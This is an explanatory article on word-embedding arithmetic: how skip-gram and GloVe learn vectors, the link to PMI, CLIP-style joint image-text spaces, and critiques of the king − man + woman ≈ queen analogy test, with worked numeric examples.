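# Vector arithmetic on word embeddings and on joint image-text embeddings

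## Word vectors, co-occurrence and shared image-text spaces

A word embedding represents a word as a vector, which is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred of them. A vector is also a point in space: two numbers fix a point on a page, three fix a point in a room, and distances and angles work the same way with three hundred. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues pointed out in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) that many earlier language systems treated words as entries in a numbered list, with no measure of similarity between them. In an embedding, words with related meanings tend to lie near each other. Word vectors can also be added and subtracted. In the standard example, king − man + woman gives a vector close to queen. Newer models that place pictures and text in one space allow the same arithmetic on photographs.

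### Sums, lengths and angles

For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), adding or subtracting the matching numbers gives u + v = (7, 7) and u − v = (−1, 1). The difference u − v is the offset from v to u, so adding it to v gives u.

The length of u follows from Pythagoras: √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing a vector by its own length (unit normalisation) keeps the direction and sets the length to 1, so u becomes (0.6, 0.8) and v becomes (0.8, 0.6). Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To get it, take the dot product (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results) and divide by both lengths:

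cos(u, v) = (3·4 + 4·3) / (5·5) = 24/25 = 0.96

So u and v point in almost the same direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are perpendicular and have a cosine of 0, while opposite vectors have a cosine of −1. Length doesn't affect the cosine, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1. For unit vectors, the dot product equals the cosine.

Length does matter when vectors are added. The vector (30, 40) points the same way as u, but it is so much longer than v that adding v barely changes its direction. The sum, (34, 43), has a cosine above 0.999 with u. If both vectors are normalised first, the sum is (1.4, 1.4), which points exactly halfway between them. Two researchers who both report on "u + v" may therefore have computed different things, depending on whether they normalised first.

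### How skip-gram learns a vector

Word2vec is software by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google. Its best-known method, skip-gram, moves a window over a large body of text (a corpus) and collects pairs of neighbouring words. In "the boat crossed cold water", a window of two words on each side pairs *crossed* with *the*, *boat*, *cold* and *water*. The middle word is called the centre word, and its neighbours are called its contexts.

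Every vocabulary item gets two vectors, one for its appearances as a centre word (w) and one for its appearances as a context (c). Goldberg and Levy (2014) suggest in *word2vec Explained* that this is because words hardly ever occur next to themselves, so the pair (dog, dog) should get a low score. That would be impossible with a single vector for both roles, since a vector's dot product with itself is its squared length, which is never negative.

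In its basic form skip-gram predicts neighbours. It gives context c the probability exp(w·c) divided by the sum of exp(w·c′) over every context c′ in the vocabulary. With 100,000 to 10 million words that sum costs too much to compute at each step. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, put a cheaper task in its place, which they called negative sampling: tell real pairs from random ones. The model's probability that a pair is real is σ(w·c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For each real pair the program draws k random contexts n₁ … n_k, the negative samples, and training raises the value of

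log σ(w·c) + log σ(−w·n₁) + … + log σ(−w·n_k)

The first term grows with the dot product of the real pair, and the others grow as the dot products of the random pairs fall. The random pairs are essential because without them, as Goldberg and Levy note, all the vectors could be identical, with dot products of about 40, and every probability would be practically 1.

Suppose a training step uses the real pair (boat, water) and one random negative sample, (boat, senate). Before the update, the vectors are w = (1, 0.5) for *boat*, c = (0.2, 0.4) for *water* and n = (0.6, 0.4) for *senate*.

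1. Compute the scores. w·c = 0.4, which gives a probability of 0.60, and w·n = 0.8, which gives 0.69. At this point the model rates the random pair as the likelier one.
2. Compute the errors. The real pair should have 1 and is 0.40 short. The random pair should have 0 and is 0.69 too high.
3. Move the vectors in proportion to the errors, with a step size (learning rate) of 0.5. Add 0.5 · 0.40 · w to c, which gives (0.40, 0.50). Subtract 0.5 · 0.69 · w from n, which gives (0.26, 0.23). Add 0.5 · (0.40 · c − 0.69 · n), with the old c and n, to w, which gives (0.83, 0.44).
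4. Score the pairs again. The real pair now has 0.64 and the random one 0.58.

The step size of 0.5 makes the change visible; Mikolov and colleagues started at 0.025. All other vectors in the vocabulary stay the same. *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained* (2014) explains that the purpose of sampling is to avoid updating every vector. A real run repeats the step over billions of pairs. Users then normally keep the w vectors and drop the c vectors.

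Several settings affect which pairs count. Mikolov and colleagues recommended 5 to 20 negatives for small corpora and 2 to 5 for large ones. They drew negatives in proportion to word frequency raised to the power 3/4, which slightly favours rare words. They also discarded most occurrences of very common words. At their usual threshold, a word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences.

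*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) presents the main alternative to skip-gram. It first counts how often each word j occurs near each word i over the whole corpus, written X(i,j), while skip-gram works through one window at a time. It then fits the vectors, plus one adjustable constant b per word and per context, so that w(i)·c(j) + b(i) + b(j) is as close as possible to log X(i,j) in weighted squared error. The weight is zero for pairs that never co-occur and reaches its maximum at 100 co-occurrences.

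### What the dot products measure

Skip-gram's objective contains no explicit term for meaning. The informal explanation for why similar words get similar vectors is that training moves the vectors for *boat* and *ship* towards the context vectors of *harbour* and *sail*, and so towards each other. Goldberg and Levy called this explanation "very hand-wavy". They also asked why the method yields good representations, and answered, "We don't really know."

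Part of an answer came from an older statistic. Let P(i,j) be the share of all word pairs in a corpus that consist of i and j, and let P(i) and P(j) be the shares in which each takes part. The co-occurrence ratio, in the notation of Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, is

M(i,j) = P(i,j) / (P(i)P(j))

It tells how many times more often i and j occur together than chance would have it. Pointwise mutual information, PMI, is its logarithm: zero for a chance-level pair, positive for words that attract each other and negative for words that avoid each other. Church and Hanks proposed it as a measure of word association in 1990. Suppose a tiny corpus yields 1,000 pairs:

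| Word i | Context j | Pairs (i,j) | Pairs with i | Pairs with j | M(i,j) | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boat | water | 40 | 100 | 200 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| boat | rail | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −∞ |
| boat | the | 60 | 100 | 700 | 0.86 | −0.15 |
| train | water | 5 | 100 | 200 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| train | rail | 25 | 100 | 100 | 2.50 | 0.92 |
| train | the | 70 | 100 | 700 | 1.00 | 0 |

In the first row, the ratio is 0.040 / (0.100 × 0.200) = 2, and its natural logarithm is 0.69. *Boat* occurs more often with *the* (60 times) than with *water* (40 times), but *the* occurs with everything, and the ratio corrects for that.

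*Boat* and *rail* never occur together, so their PMI is log 0, or minus infinity. A common fix is to replace this value with 0, but the pair would then score higher than *train* and *water*, which occur together five times and have a negative PMI. Levy and Goldberg describe this inconsistency in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, along with the usual remedy, positive PMI, which also sets every negative value to 0.

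Their main result ties PMI to skip-gram. Take *boat* and *water* again, with k = 5 negatives per real pair. The corpus has 100 real pairs with *boat*, so the program makes up 500 random ones. If it draws contexts in plain proportion to frequency, a fifth of those, 100 pairs, contain *water*. Training therefore meets the pair (boat, water) 140 times, and 40 of those are real. The best probability the model can assign is 40/140, and the dot product that produces it is log(40/100) = −0.92. In general the best dot product is the logarithm of real occurrences over random ones, which works out as

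w·c = PMI(w,c) − log k

Here that is 0.69 − 1.61 = −0.92. So a word2vec model that reached its optimum would be a compressed table of PMI values, all shifted by the same constant.

The dot products in real models do not reach PMI − log k. The equation holds only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its own best value. Levy and Goldberg trained on English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. At k = 5, vectors of 100 dimensions ended 39% away from the best possible value of the objective, and vectors of 1,000 dimensions ended 7% away. Training penalizes errors on frequent pairs more heavily, so the vectors fit those pairs more accurately. Fan (2026), in *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings*, checked the relation at 100 dimensions on the Brown Corpus, a small collection of English texts. The trained values rose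 by only about 0.70 for each unit of PMI, where the formula requires 1, though a small corpus is a harsh test.

More recent theory describes the compression itself. According to *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), word2vec vectors with d dimensions correspond to the top d eigenvectors of a normalised co-occurrence matrix. Eigenvectors are, loosely, the separate patterns of co-occurrence that make up the whole table, and the top ones are the strongest. More dimensions add finer patterns. The entries of this matrix are almost PMI values. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) includes a proof that the two differ only in third-order and higher terms. For *boat* and *water*, the normalised entry is 0.67 and the PMI is 0.69.

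### One space for images and text

The method of pulling together the vectors of things that occur together, and pushing apart the rest, also works for things other than words. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, applied it to 400 million captioned images from the internet to train OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP is a dual encoder, in which one neural network turns an image into a vector and another turns a text into a vector of the same size. It normalises both vectors to unit length. The space they share is called a joint embedding space.

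Training goes in batches of N image-caption pairs, with N = 32,768 for CLIP. The program computes the cosine of every image with every caption, N × N numbers, of which N belong to true pairs. For image i, with image vector x(i) and caption vectors y(j), the loss is

−log [ exp(x(i)·y(i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(x(i)·y(j)/τ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the model gives the right caption among the N. A second loss does the same for each caption over all N images, and training lowers the average of the two. The temperature τ, which the model learns along with its other parameters, sets how strongly a difference in cosine affects the probability. Suppose a batch has two pairs, and an image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the other. At τ = 0.07, CLIP's starting value, the right caption gets a probability of 0.81. At 0.01, the lowest value CLIP's training allowed, it gets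 more than 0.9999. A true pair therefore needs a higher cosine than the mismatched pairs, but not one near 1. After training, image vectors and text vectors lie in separate regions of the space.

Radford and colleagues first tried to predict each caption word for word, but found it far more efficient to match whole captions to images. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) then showed in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* that the captions need not be clean. They trained their model, ALIGN, on 1.8 billion images with the raw descriptive text that web pages attach to them.

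SigLIP, introduced by Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), most closely resembles word2vec. Its loss treats each of the N × N image-caption pairs as a separate yes-or-no question scored with σ, as skip-gram's negative sampling does, so captions no longer compete with one another. CLIP's original loss is also related to PMI. Mutual information is the average PMI over all pairs, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows that the mutual information between image vectors and text vectors is at least log N minus the loss. Lowering the loss raises this lower bound, but never above log N, which is about 10.4 for CLIP's batch size.

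A shared space makes image search simple. A system embeds the query text, computes its cosine with every stored image vector and returns the images with the highest values. It can find captions for an image the same way. The usual score is Recall@K, the share of queries whose correct match is among the top K results. On MSCOCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, Jia and colleagues report a text-to-image Recall@1 of 37.8% for CLIP and 45.6% for ALIGN, neither trained on that set. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.9% for Google's model of the same name. That model handles text, images, audio and video, whereas CLIP has two separate encoders, but it is still trained contrastively and still uses cosine for search. On Flickr30K, another set of captioned photographs, *Let ViT Speak* (2026) reports 66.9% for CLIP, 75.3% for SigLIP and 85.3% for its successor,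 SigLIP 2.

A joint image-text space can group similar content together and still be bad at telling individual pairs apart. In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave every image the caption of a similar image and recomputed the standard scores for 22 models. For the substitutions that two human judges both called wrong, Recall@1 fell from 56.0% to 2.5% in the median model. A broader measure, the overlap between an image's 50 nearest neighbours and those of its caption, fell only from 0.256 to 0.197, because pictures of skiing still lie near each other, as do captions about skiing, regardless of which caption is paired with which picture.

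Zero-shot classification, or classification without training examples, is retrieval from a short list of captions. To sort photographs into a thousand categories, a model embeds the sentence "A photo of a {label}." for each category and gives each photograph the label whose sentence vector has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's vector. In 2021 CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million training images. Putting the label in a sentence helps, partly because a bare label can be ambiguous. ImageNet's "crane", for example, can be a bird or a construction machine. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet from the template, and a further 3.5 points by writing 80 different sentences for each category and using the average of their vectors as the category's vector.

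## The constant offset between related words

In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) compared the offsets, or differences between the vectors, of singular and plural nouns. They found that *apple* − *apples* and *family* − *families* are both close to *car* − *cars*. From cases like these, they assumed that all pairs of words that share a relation are "related by the same constant offset".

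The usual notation for an analogy is a : a\* :: b : b\*, which reads "a is to a\* as b is to b\*", as in man : woman :: king : queen. The assumption then becomes

a\* − a ≈ b\* − b

for any two pairs in the relation. Moving b to the other side gives b\* ≈ b − a + a\*, or queen ≈ king − man + woman. If the assumption holds, there is one vector for "plural of" and another for "female counterpart of", and each works on any suitable word.

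### The parallelogram

Four points that satisfy a\* − a = b\* − b form the corners of a parallelogram. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) proposed that people solve verbal analogies as if by completing this parallelogram. In their model, concepts are points in a space, and the ideal answer lies at b + a\* − a. The closer an available answer is to that point, the more likely people are to choose it.

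They illustrated the model with eight kinship terms at the corners of a cube. Son is at (0, 0, 0), Daughter at (0, 0, 1) and Uncle at (1, 1, 0). For Son : Daughter :: Uncle : ?, the ideal point is (1, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1) − (0, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 1), the corner for Aunt.

That cube proves little, because the psychologists chose its coordinates themselves. For a real test, they used 30 mammals. Nancy Henley had asked people to rate how different the mammals were from one another, and a scaling program had converted the ratings into points in three dimensions, roughly size, ferocity and humanness. Rumelhart and Abrahamson gave 35 students 30 analogies about these mammals, such as rat : pig :: goat : ?, each with four possible answers at different distances from the ideal point. Students made the closest answer their first choice 70.9% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance, and the most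 distant under 5% of the time.

In another experiment, they used only analogies to teach students about an imaginary animal, the "bof", whose intended position in the space was between elephant and camel. The students then rated how much a bof differed from each real mammal, and their average ratings correlated at 0.95 with the distances in the space.

Rumelhart and Abrahamson didn't think the model covered all analogies. They pointed out that it excludes relations between a category and its members, because the word *animal*, for example, has no sensible place among the points for individual animals.

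Later tests with word embeddings and many more relations gave the parallelogram model less support. *Parallelograms revisited* (Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, 2020) collected people's answers to hundreds of analogies. Ranking words by their similarity to b, ignoring a and a\*, predicted the full spread of answers better than the parallelogram did. But the answers people give aren't always the ones people think are good. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reused 846 of those problems, added answers from six language models, and had 390 people rate the results. On average, the models' answers got higher ratings than the human ones. Their advantage was larger where they fitted the parallelogram better in GloVe vectors, while similarity to b did not explain it. So the parallelogram seems to describe how people judge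 analogies better than how they come up with them.

### 3CosAdd, worked through

To answer a question with vectors, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig computed the point where the missing word ought to be and took the word nearest to it. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, gave the method its usual name, 3CosAdd:

b\* = argmax over x in V of cos(x, b − a + a\*)

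V is the vocabulary minus the three question words, and argmax picks the x in V with the highest value. Excluding the question words affects the results a lot. The method normalises all word vectors to unit length before adding them.

In an invented example with three-number vectors, man = (4, 1, 8), woman = (1, 4, 8) and king = (8, 4, 1). Each vector has length 9, so normalising them would not change the answer.

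1. Subtract *man* from *woman*. The offset is (−3, 3, 0).
2. Add the offset to *king*. The target is (5, 7, 1).
3. Compute the cosine of the target with every word. For *queen* = (4, 7, 4), this is (20 + 49 + 4) / (9 × 8.66) = 0.94.

| Word | Vector | Cosine with (5, 7, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| queen | (4, 7, 4) | 0.94 |
| king (question word) | (8, 4, 1) | 0.89 |
| actress | (0, 9, 0) | 0.81 |
| castle | (7, 4, −4) | 0.76 |
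| woman (question word) | (1, 4, 8) | 0.53 |
| man (question word) | (4, 1, 8) | 0.45 |

The answer is *queen*, although no word sits exactly at the target. Levy and Goldberg showed that for unit vectors the same word wins if one skips the vector addition and computes

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a\*)

*Queen* gets 0.79 − 0.68 + 0.79 = 0.90, and *castle* gets 0.84 − 0 − 0.11 = 0.73. Each total is the cosine in the table multiplied by the same constant, so the words rank in the same order. In this form, 3CosAdd searches for a word that is similar to *king* and *woman* and dissimilar to *man*.

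### The tests of 2013

The first test of the constant offset, by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, used vectors from a recurrent neural language model rather than word2vec. This type of network processes text word by word, keeps a running summary of the sentence in a hidden layer and predicts the next word. The weights that link each input word to the hidden layer serve as that word's vector. The training text was 320 million words of broadcast news, with a vocabulary of 82,000 words.

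Their main test had 8,000 questions, all of them grammatical: comparatives and superlatives, plurals and possessives, and verb forms. To write them, they took 100 very frequent words from each of four categories, matched each with five random others from the same category and used both directions (see : saw and saw : see). For comparison they trained vectors on the same text with latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that compresses a table of word counts. The percentages of correct answers were:

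| Vectors | Dimensions | Adjectives | Nouns | Verbs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSA (best size) | 320 | 11.3 | 18.1 | 20.7 | 16.5 |
| Recurrent model | 320 | 18.2 | 19.0 | 45.0 | 28.5 |
| Recurrent model | 640 | 21.0 | 25.2 | 54.8 | 34.7 |
| Recurrent models, combined | 1,600 | 23.9 | 29.2 | 62.2 | 39.6 |

An accuracy of 39.6% is high, since guessing would get a small fraction of one percent. The comparison with LSA is fairer at equal size, where LSA scored 16.5% against 28.5%, and most of that gap comes from verbs. On nouns, which include the *apple* and *apples* example, the two methods were almost level at 320 dimensions.

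To test meaning, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig used 69 of the 79 relations from SemEval-2012, a shared competition in language processing. Each relation comes with a few example pairs, such as clothing : shirt, and the task is to rank other pairs, such as dish : bowl, by how well they fit. The score is Spearman's correlation between the system's ranking and the human one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no correlation. The recurrent vectors reached 0.275, against 0.230 for the best previous system. That is a weak correlation, but nobody had trained the vectors for the task.

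The paper uses king and queen only as an illustration. Its abstract includes the sum king − man + woman ≈ queen, and a diagram shows the offsets of three male-female pairs, but none of its 8,000 questions concerns gender.

The word2vec paper of the same year introduced a larger question set, now usually called the Google analogy test set. Mikolov and colleagues wrote lists of word pairs by hand and combined them into 19,544 questions, of which 8,869 are semantic, in five types, and 10,675 are grammatical, in nine types. The semantic types are common capitals, all capitals, currencies, American cities and their states, and male-female pairs. A list of 68 American cities yielded about 2,500 questions. Only an exact match counts as correct, so a synonym counts as an error. *Google analogy test set (State of the art)*, a results page of the Association for Computational Linguistics, reports that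 countries and their capitals make up more than half of the semantic questions.

The paper compared four kinds of 640-dimensional vectors, all trained on the same 320 million words. Skip-gram and CBOW (continuous bag-of-words) were new. CBOW predicts the middle word from the average of its neighbours' vectors.

| Vectors | Semantic questions (%) | Grammatical questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model | 9 | 36 |
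| Feedforward neural model | 23 | 53 |
| CBOW | 24 | 64 |
| Skip-gram | 55 | 59 |

The constant-offset claim first rested on vectors from a recurrent network, which got only 9% of the semantic questions right. Skip-gram vectors with 1,000 dimensions, trained on 6 billion words of Google News, got 66.1% of the semantic questions right and 65.6% overall. The evidence for offsets that carry meaning, as opposed to grammar, therefore comes much more from skip-gram.

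These scores have changed less over time than one might expect. The ACL page lists scores of 81.9% on semantic questions and 69.3% on grammatical ones for GloVe vectors from 2014, trained on 42 billion words. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, retrained GloVe on newer text, about twice as much as in the comparable 2014 version, and got 71.8% overall, compared with 71.7% before. Scores are much lower with very small corpora. Fan trained skip-gram on the Brown Corpus and got between 1.2% and 1.6%.

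### Four different claims

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig do not specify how close the two offsets must be for the ≈ in their equation to hold. People have since interpreted the ≈ as at least four different claims, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

| Claim | What has to hold | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal offsets | a\* − a and b\* − b have nearly the same length and direction | (−3, 3, 0) and (−4, 3, 3), which differ by a vector of length 3.2 |
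| Parallel offsets | a\* − a and b\* − b have nearly the same direction | cosine of 0.85 |
| Shared subspace | all the offsets of a relation lie within a few common dimensions | two pairs are too few to tell |
| Nearest neighbour | b\* is closer to b − a + a\* than any other candidate word | true, at 0.94 |

The strongest of the four claims is that the offsets are equal, so that the two word pairs form a parallelogram. If this held exactly, the offsets would be parallel and all lie on one line, and the target would land exactly on b\*. None of the other three claims implies equal offsets. In the invented example, 3CosAdd still finds *queen* even though the two offsets differ by a vector three quarters as long as the offset from *man* to *woman*.

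In the word2vec paper, Mikolov and colleagues found that averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using a single pair, raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. This is consistent with each pair's offset being a common vector plus its own error, since averaging cancels part of the errors. If the offset were constant, averaging would not improve accuracy.

Requiring offsets only to be parallel is looser, because their lengths can differ. Levy and Goldberg tested this version with a method they called PairDirection, which picks the x that maximises cos(x − b, a\* − a). In the invented example it picks *actress*, at 0.97, over *queen*, at 0.85. *Actress* lies in the female direction from *king* but far away, and PairDirection ignores distance. This was also a problem with real vectors. On the Google questions, skip-gram vectors scored 62.7% with 3CosAdd and 14.5% with PairDirection.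 On the SemEval relations, PairDirection did better, with 44.8% against 38.5% for 3CosAdd. The candidate pairs there are already related, so the task is mostly to judge direction.

Levy and Goldberg also found, and confirmed with Mikolov and his co-authors, that the SemEval scores in the 2013 paper came from PairDirection, although the paper gives the 3CosAdd formula for them. The correlation of 0.275 is therefore evidence about parallel offsets, unlike the 39.6%, which is evidence about nearest neighbours.

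Length and direction also match human judgements differently. Peterson and colleagues compared the offsets of word pairs with people's ratings of how similar the relations were. Cosine, which measures only direction, worked best for relations like farmer : tractor and failed for contrasts like old : young, where a distance measure that includes length did better. Liu and colleagues adjusted GloVe vectors so that b − a + a\* landed closer to b\*. The correlations with human ratings stayed low, rising from 0.16 to 0.24 for that closeness and only from 0.19 to 0.22 for parallel offsets.

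A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. The offsets of a relation can lie in the same subspace but point in different directions, so a shared subspace does not imply a constant offset. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) lie on the same line but are opposites, and (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) lie in the same plane but are perpendicular. Mikolov and colleagues also recalled earlier work that used subspaces for words themselves, in which searching within a subspace found words with similar endings in languages that have many word endings.

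*ICA Lens* (2026) applies independent component analysis, which splits vectors into separate directions that people can try to label, to the token embeddings of Qwen 3.5 2B, a small language model. *King* and *queen* share a component labeled "Royal". *Queen* also has strong components for "Woman, Female" and for the letter Q, while the top components of *king* include one for the letter K but none for maleness. The offset between the two words therefore mixes gender with spelling, and there is no reason for the spelling part to recur between *man* and *woman*.

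Analogy accuracy measures the nearest-neighbour claim, which depends on which other words are in the vocabulary. If *empress* is added to the invented example at (4, 8, 1), its cosine with the target is 0.99, so 3CosAdd returns *empress*, which counts as wrong, although the vectors for *king* and *queen* haven't changed. A right answer can also appear among poor ones. Church (2016), in *Word2Vec*, listed the ten words nearest to king − man + woman. *Queen* came first, but only two of the ten were feminine and singular. In the word2vec paper's examples, adding the offset from *copper* to *Cu* correctly gives *Zn* for *zinc* and *Au* for *gold*, but it gives *plutonium* for *uranium*.

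Some tests are easier to pass than the nearest-neighbour test. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, looked for analogies between speech sounds in models trained on audio, such as [b] ≈ [d] − [t] + [p]. They counted an analogy as a success if the computed vector was closer to [b] than an average different sound was, but not as close as another recording of [b]. With WavLM, a speech model trained on English, 92% of the analogies passed on English recordings and 93% on recordings from 95 other languages, compared with 19% for a standard set of acoustic features. An analogy can pass this test even if several other sounds are closer to the result than [b] is, so the 92% isn't comparable with skip-gram's 65.6%.

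## What a correct analogy answer measures

A correct answer to an analogy question supports the constant-offset claim only if the offset produced it. From 2014 onwards, several researchers found that it often had not. 3CosAdd gets many right answers because words like *king* and *queen* are similar, and it relies on a rule that forbids answering with a word from the question. Most of these critics concluded that the test score is a poor way to find out whether embeddings have regular offsets, not that embeddings lack them.

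### Three similarities in one sum

Levy and Goldberg showed that 3CosAdd can be written as cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a\*), which contains three similarities between words and no offset. A candidate that is very similar to b can therefore score highest even if it is hardly more similar to a\* than to a.

Their example is London : England :: Baghdad : ?, which 3CosAdd answers with *Mosul*, an Iraqi city, instead of *Iraq*. This happened with skip-gram vectors and also with sparse count vectors. A sparse count vector has a separate dimension for every context in the corpus and holds the word's positive PMI with that context. The contexts here were words at particular positions, such as *river* one word to the right, so each vector had about 760,000 dimensions, of which the average word used 1,595. The similarities between the sparse vectors were:

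| Candidate | Cosine with *England* | Cosine with *London* | Cosine with *Baghdad* | 3CosAdd | 3CosMul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

*Iraq* is more similar to *England* than *Mosul* is, as one would expect of a country. But these similarities are tiny next to those with *Baghdad*, so the geography decides the sum. Levy and Goldberg therefore proposed multiplying instead, in a method they called 3CosMul:

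cos(x, b) · cos(x, a\*) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. In a product, only the ratios between similarities affect the ranking. *Iraq* is 1.6 times as similar to *England* as *Mosul* is, while *Mosul* is only 1.2 times as similar to *Baghdad* as *Iraq* is, so *Iraq* scores higher. Skip-gram vectors can have negative cosines, so Levy and Goldberg first rescaled their cosines to lie between 0 and 1.

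They ran both methods, and PairDirection, which compares only the directions of the offsets, on the 8,000 grammatical questions of Mikolov, Yih and Zweig and on the Google questions. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Method | Vectors | Grammatical questions | Google questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3CosAdd | skip-gram | 54.0 | 62.7 |
| 3CosAdd | sparse counts | 29.0 | 45.1 |
| 3CosMul | skip-gram | 59.1 | 66.7 |
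| 3CosMul | sparse counts | 56.8 | 68.2 |
| PairDirection | skip-gram | 9.3 | 14.5 |
| PairDirection | sparse counts | 0.7 | 0.8 |

With 3CosMul, the count vectors do about as well as skip-gram. Levy and Goldberg concluded that neural training preserves patterns already in the co-occurrence counts rather than discovering them. That seems right for information about relations in general, but it is weaker as a claim about offsets, because multiplying similarities does not correspond to adding vectors. With vector addition, the count vectors score 18 points below skip-gram on the Google questions and 25 points below on the grammatical ones.

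The wrong answers also suggest that similarity to b strongly influences which word is chosen. On verb questions, both kinds of vector gave the right verb in the wrong form over ten times as often as the right form of the wrong verb. Default answers, which are wrong words given for at least ten questions of the same relation, made up 39% of skip-gram's errors. *Fresno*, for example, was the wrong answer to 82 questions about American cities and their states.

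### Barring the question words

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested skip-gram vectors on the Google analogy questions and allowed 3CosAdd to return the question words. The word nearest to b − a + a\* was b itself in 93% of cases and a\* in 5%, so king − man + woman usually gives *king* when no words are excluded.

Others found the same with different vectors. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, used the word2vec vectors that Google released, and Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, used GloVe vectors of three sizes. Their percentages of correct answers to the Google questions with 3CosAdd were:

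| Vectors | Question words barred | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, 300 dimensions | 74 | 21 |
| GloVe, 50 dimensions | 46.2 | 30.4 |
| GloVe, 100 dimensions | 63.2 | 33.5 |
| GloVe, 300 dimensions | 71.9 | 19.4 |

The largest GloVe vectors are the best of the three with the rule and the worst without it. A model's ranking can therefore depend on a rule that many readers don't know about. 3CosMul depends less on the rule. In the test by Nissim and colleagues, its score fell from 75% to 47% without it.

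Excluding the question's three words from the possible answers is reasonable, since a person who understood the task would not answer that man is to king as woman is to king. Linzen grants this, but replies that if a programmer builds such a heuristic into the solver, the solver's success is no longer good evidence about the geometry of the vectors. Even with the three words removed, the right answer has to score higher than the rest of the vocabulary, which can contain hundreds of thousands of words. How hard that is depends on how close b\* already is to b.

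### Answering without the offset

To measure this, Linzen tested altered versions of 3CosAdd. One ignores a and a\* and returns the word nearest to b. It got 70% of plural nouns right, about ten points below 3CosAdd. Another subtracts the offset instead of adding it, and still got 45% of the plurals right. The plural of a noun is often the nearest word to the singular, so correct answers to these questions are weak evidence of a plural direction.

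Plurals were the extreme case. Averaged over all 14 relations, 3CosAdd kept a clear lead over the damaged versions. Linzen compared skip-gram vectors trained with context windows of different sizes:

| Words on each side | 3CosAdd (%) | Nearest to b + a\*, ignoring a (%) | Nearest to b alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 | 24 |
| 10 | 58 | 32 | 25 |

Using the offset therefore added between 33 and 42 points to the score from similarity to b alone. The vectors from the smallest window had the lowest raw score but gave the strongest evidence for offsets.

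Linzen also tested every analogy in reverse. If a constant offset leads from singular to plural, subtracting it should lead back equally well, but accuracy fell by 11 points on average. The drop from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states is easy to explain, since many cities share a state and no single offset can lead from Illinois back to all of them. But countries and capitals pair off one to one, and accuracy there still fell from 90% to 53%. Relations with larger drops for 3CosAdd also tended to have larger drops for "nearest to b" (a correlation of 0.72).

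Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, examined the role of similarity on a broader test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, divided equally among inflection (*strong* : *stronger*), derivation (*home* : *homeless*), encyclopedic relations (*Athens* : *Greece*) and lexicographic ones, such as synonyms and opposites. Accuracy with GloVe vectors was 59% on inflection, 26% on encyclopedic relations and 8% on derivation. It rose with the similarity between b and b\*, as it did with word2vec vectors and with 3CosMul. Rogers and colleagues argue that this limits the method in principle, because a word takes part in hundreds of relations and its partners in all of them can't be among its nearest neighbours.

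Distance isn't the whole trouble. In one of their examples, b is always *marry* and b\* is always *remarry*, so the distance between them never changes, while the example pair varies:

| Example pair | Answer for *marry* |
|---|---|
| acquire : reacquire | fiancée |
| tell : retell | betrothed |
| engage : reengage | eloped |
| appear : reappear | marries |
| discover : rediscover | marrying |
| apply : reapply | remarry |

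Of the ten pairs tried, only *apply* : *reapply* gave the right answer. The offset for *re-* ("do it again") therefore varies enough from verb to verb to change the result, even though the prefix is one of the most regular in English.

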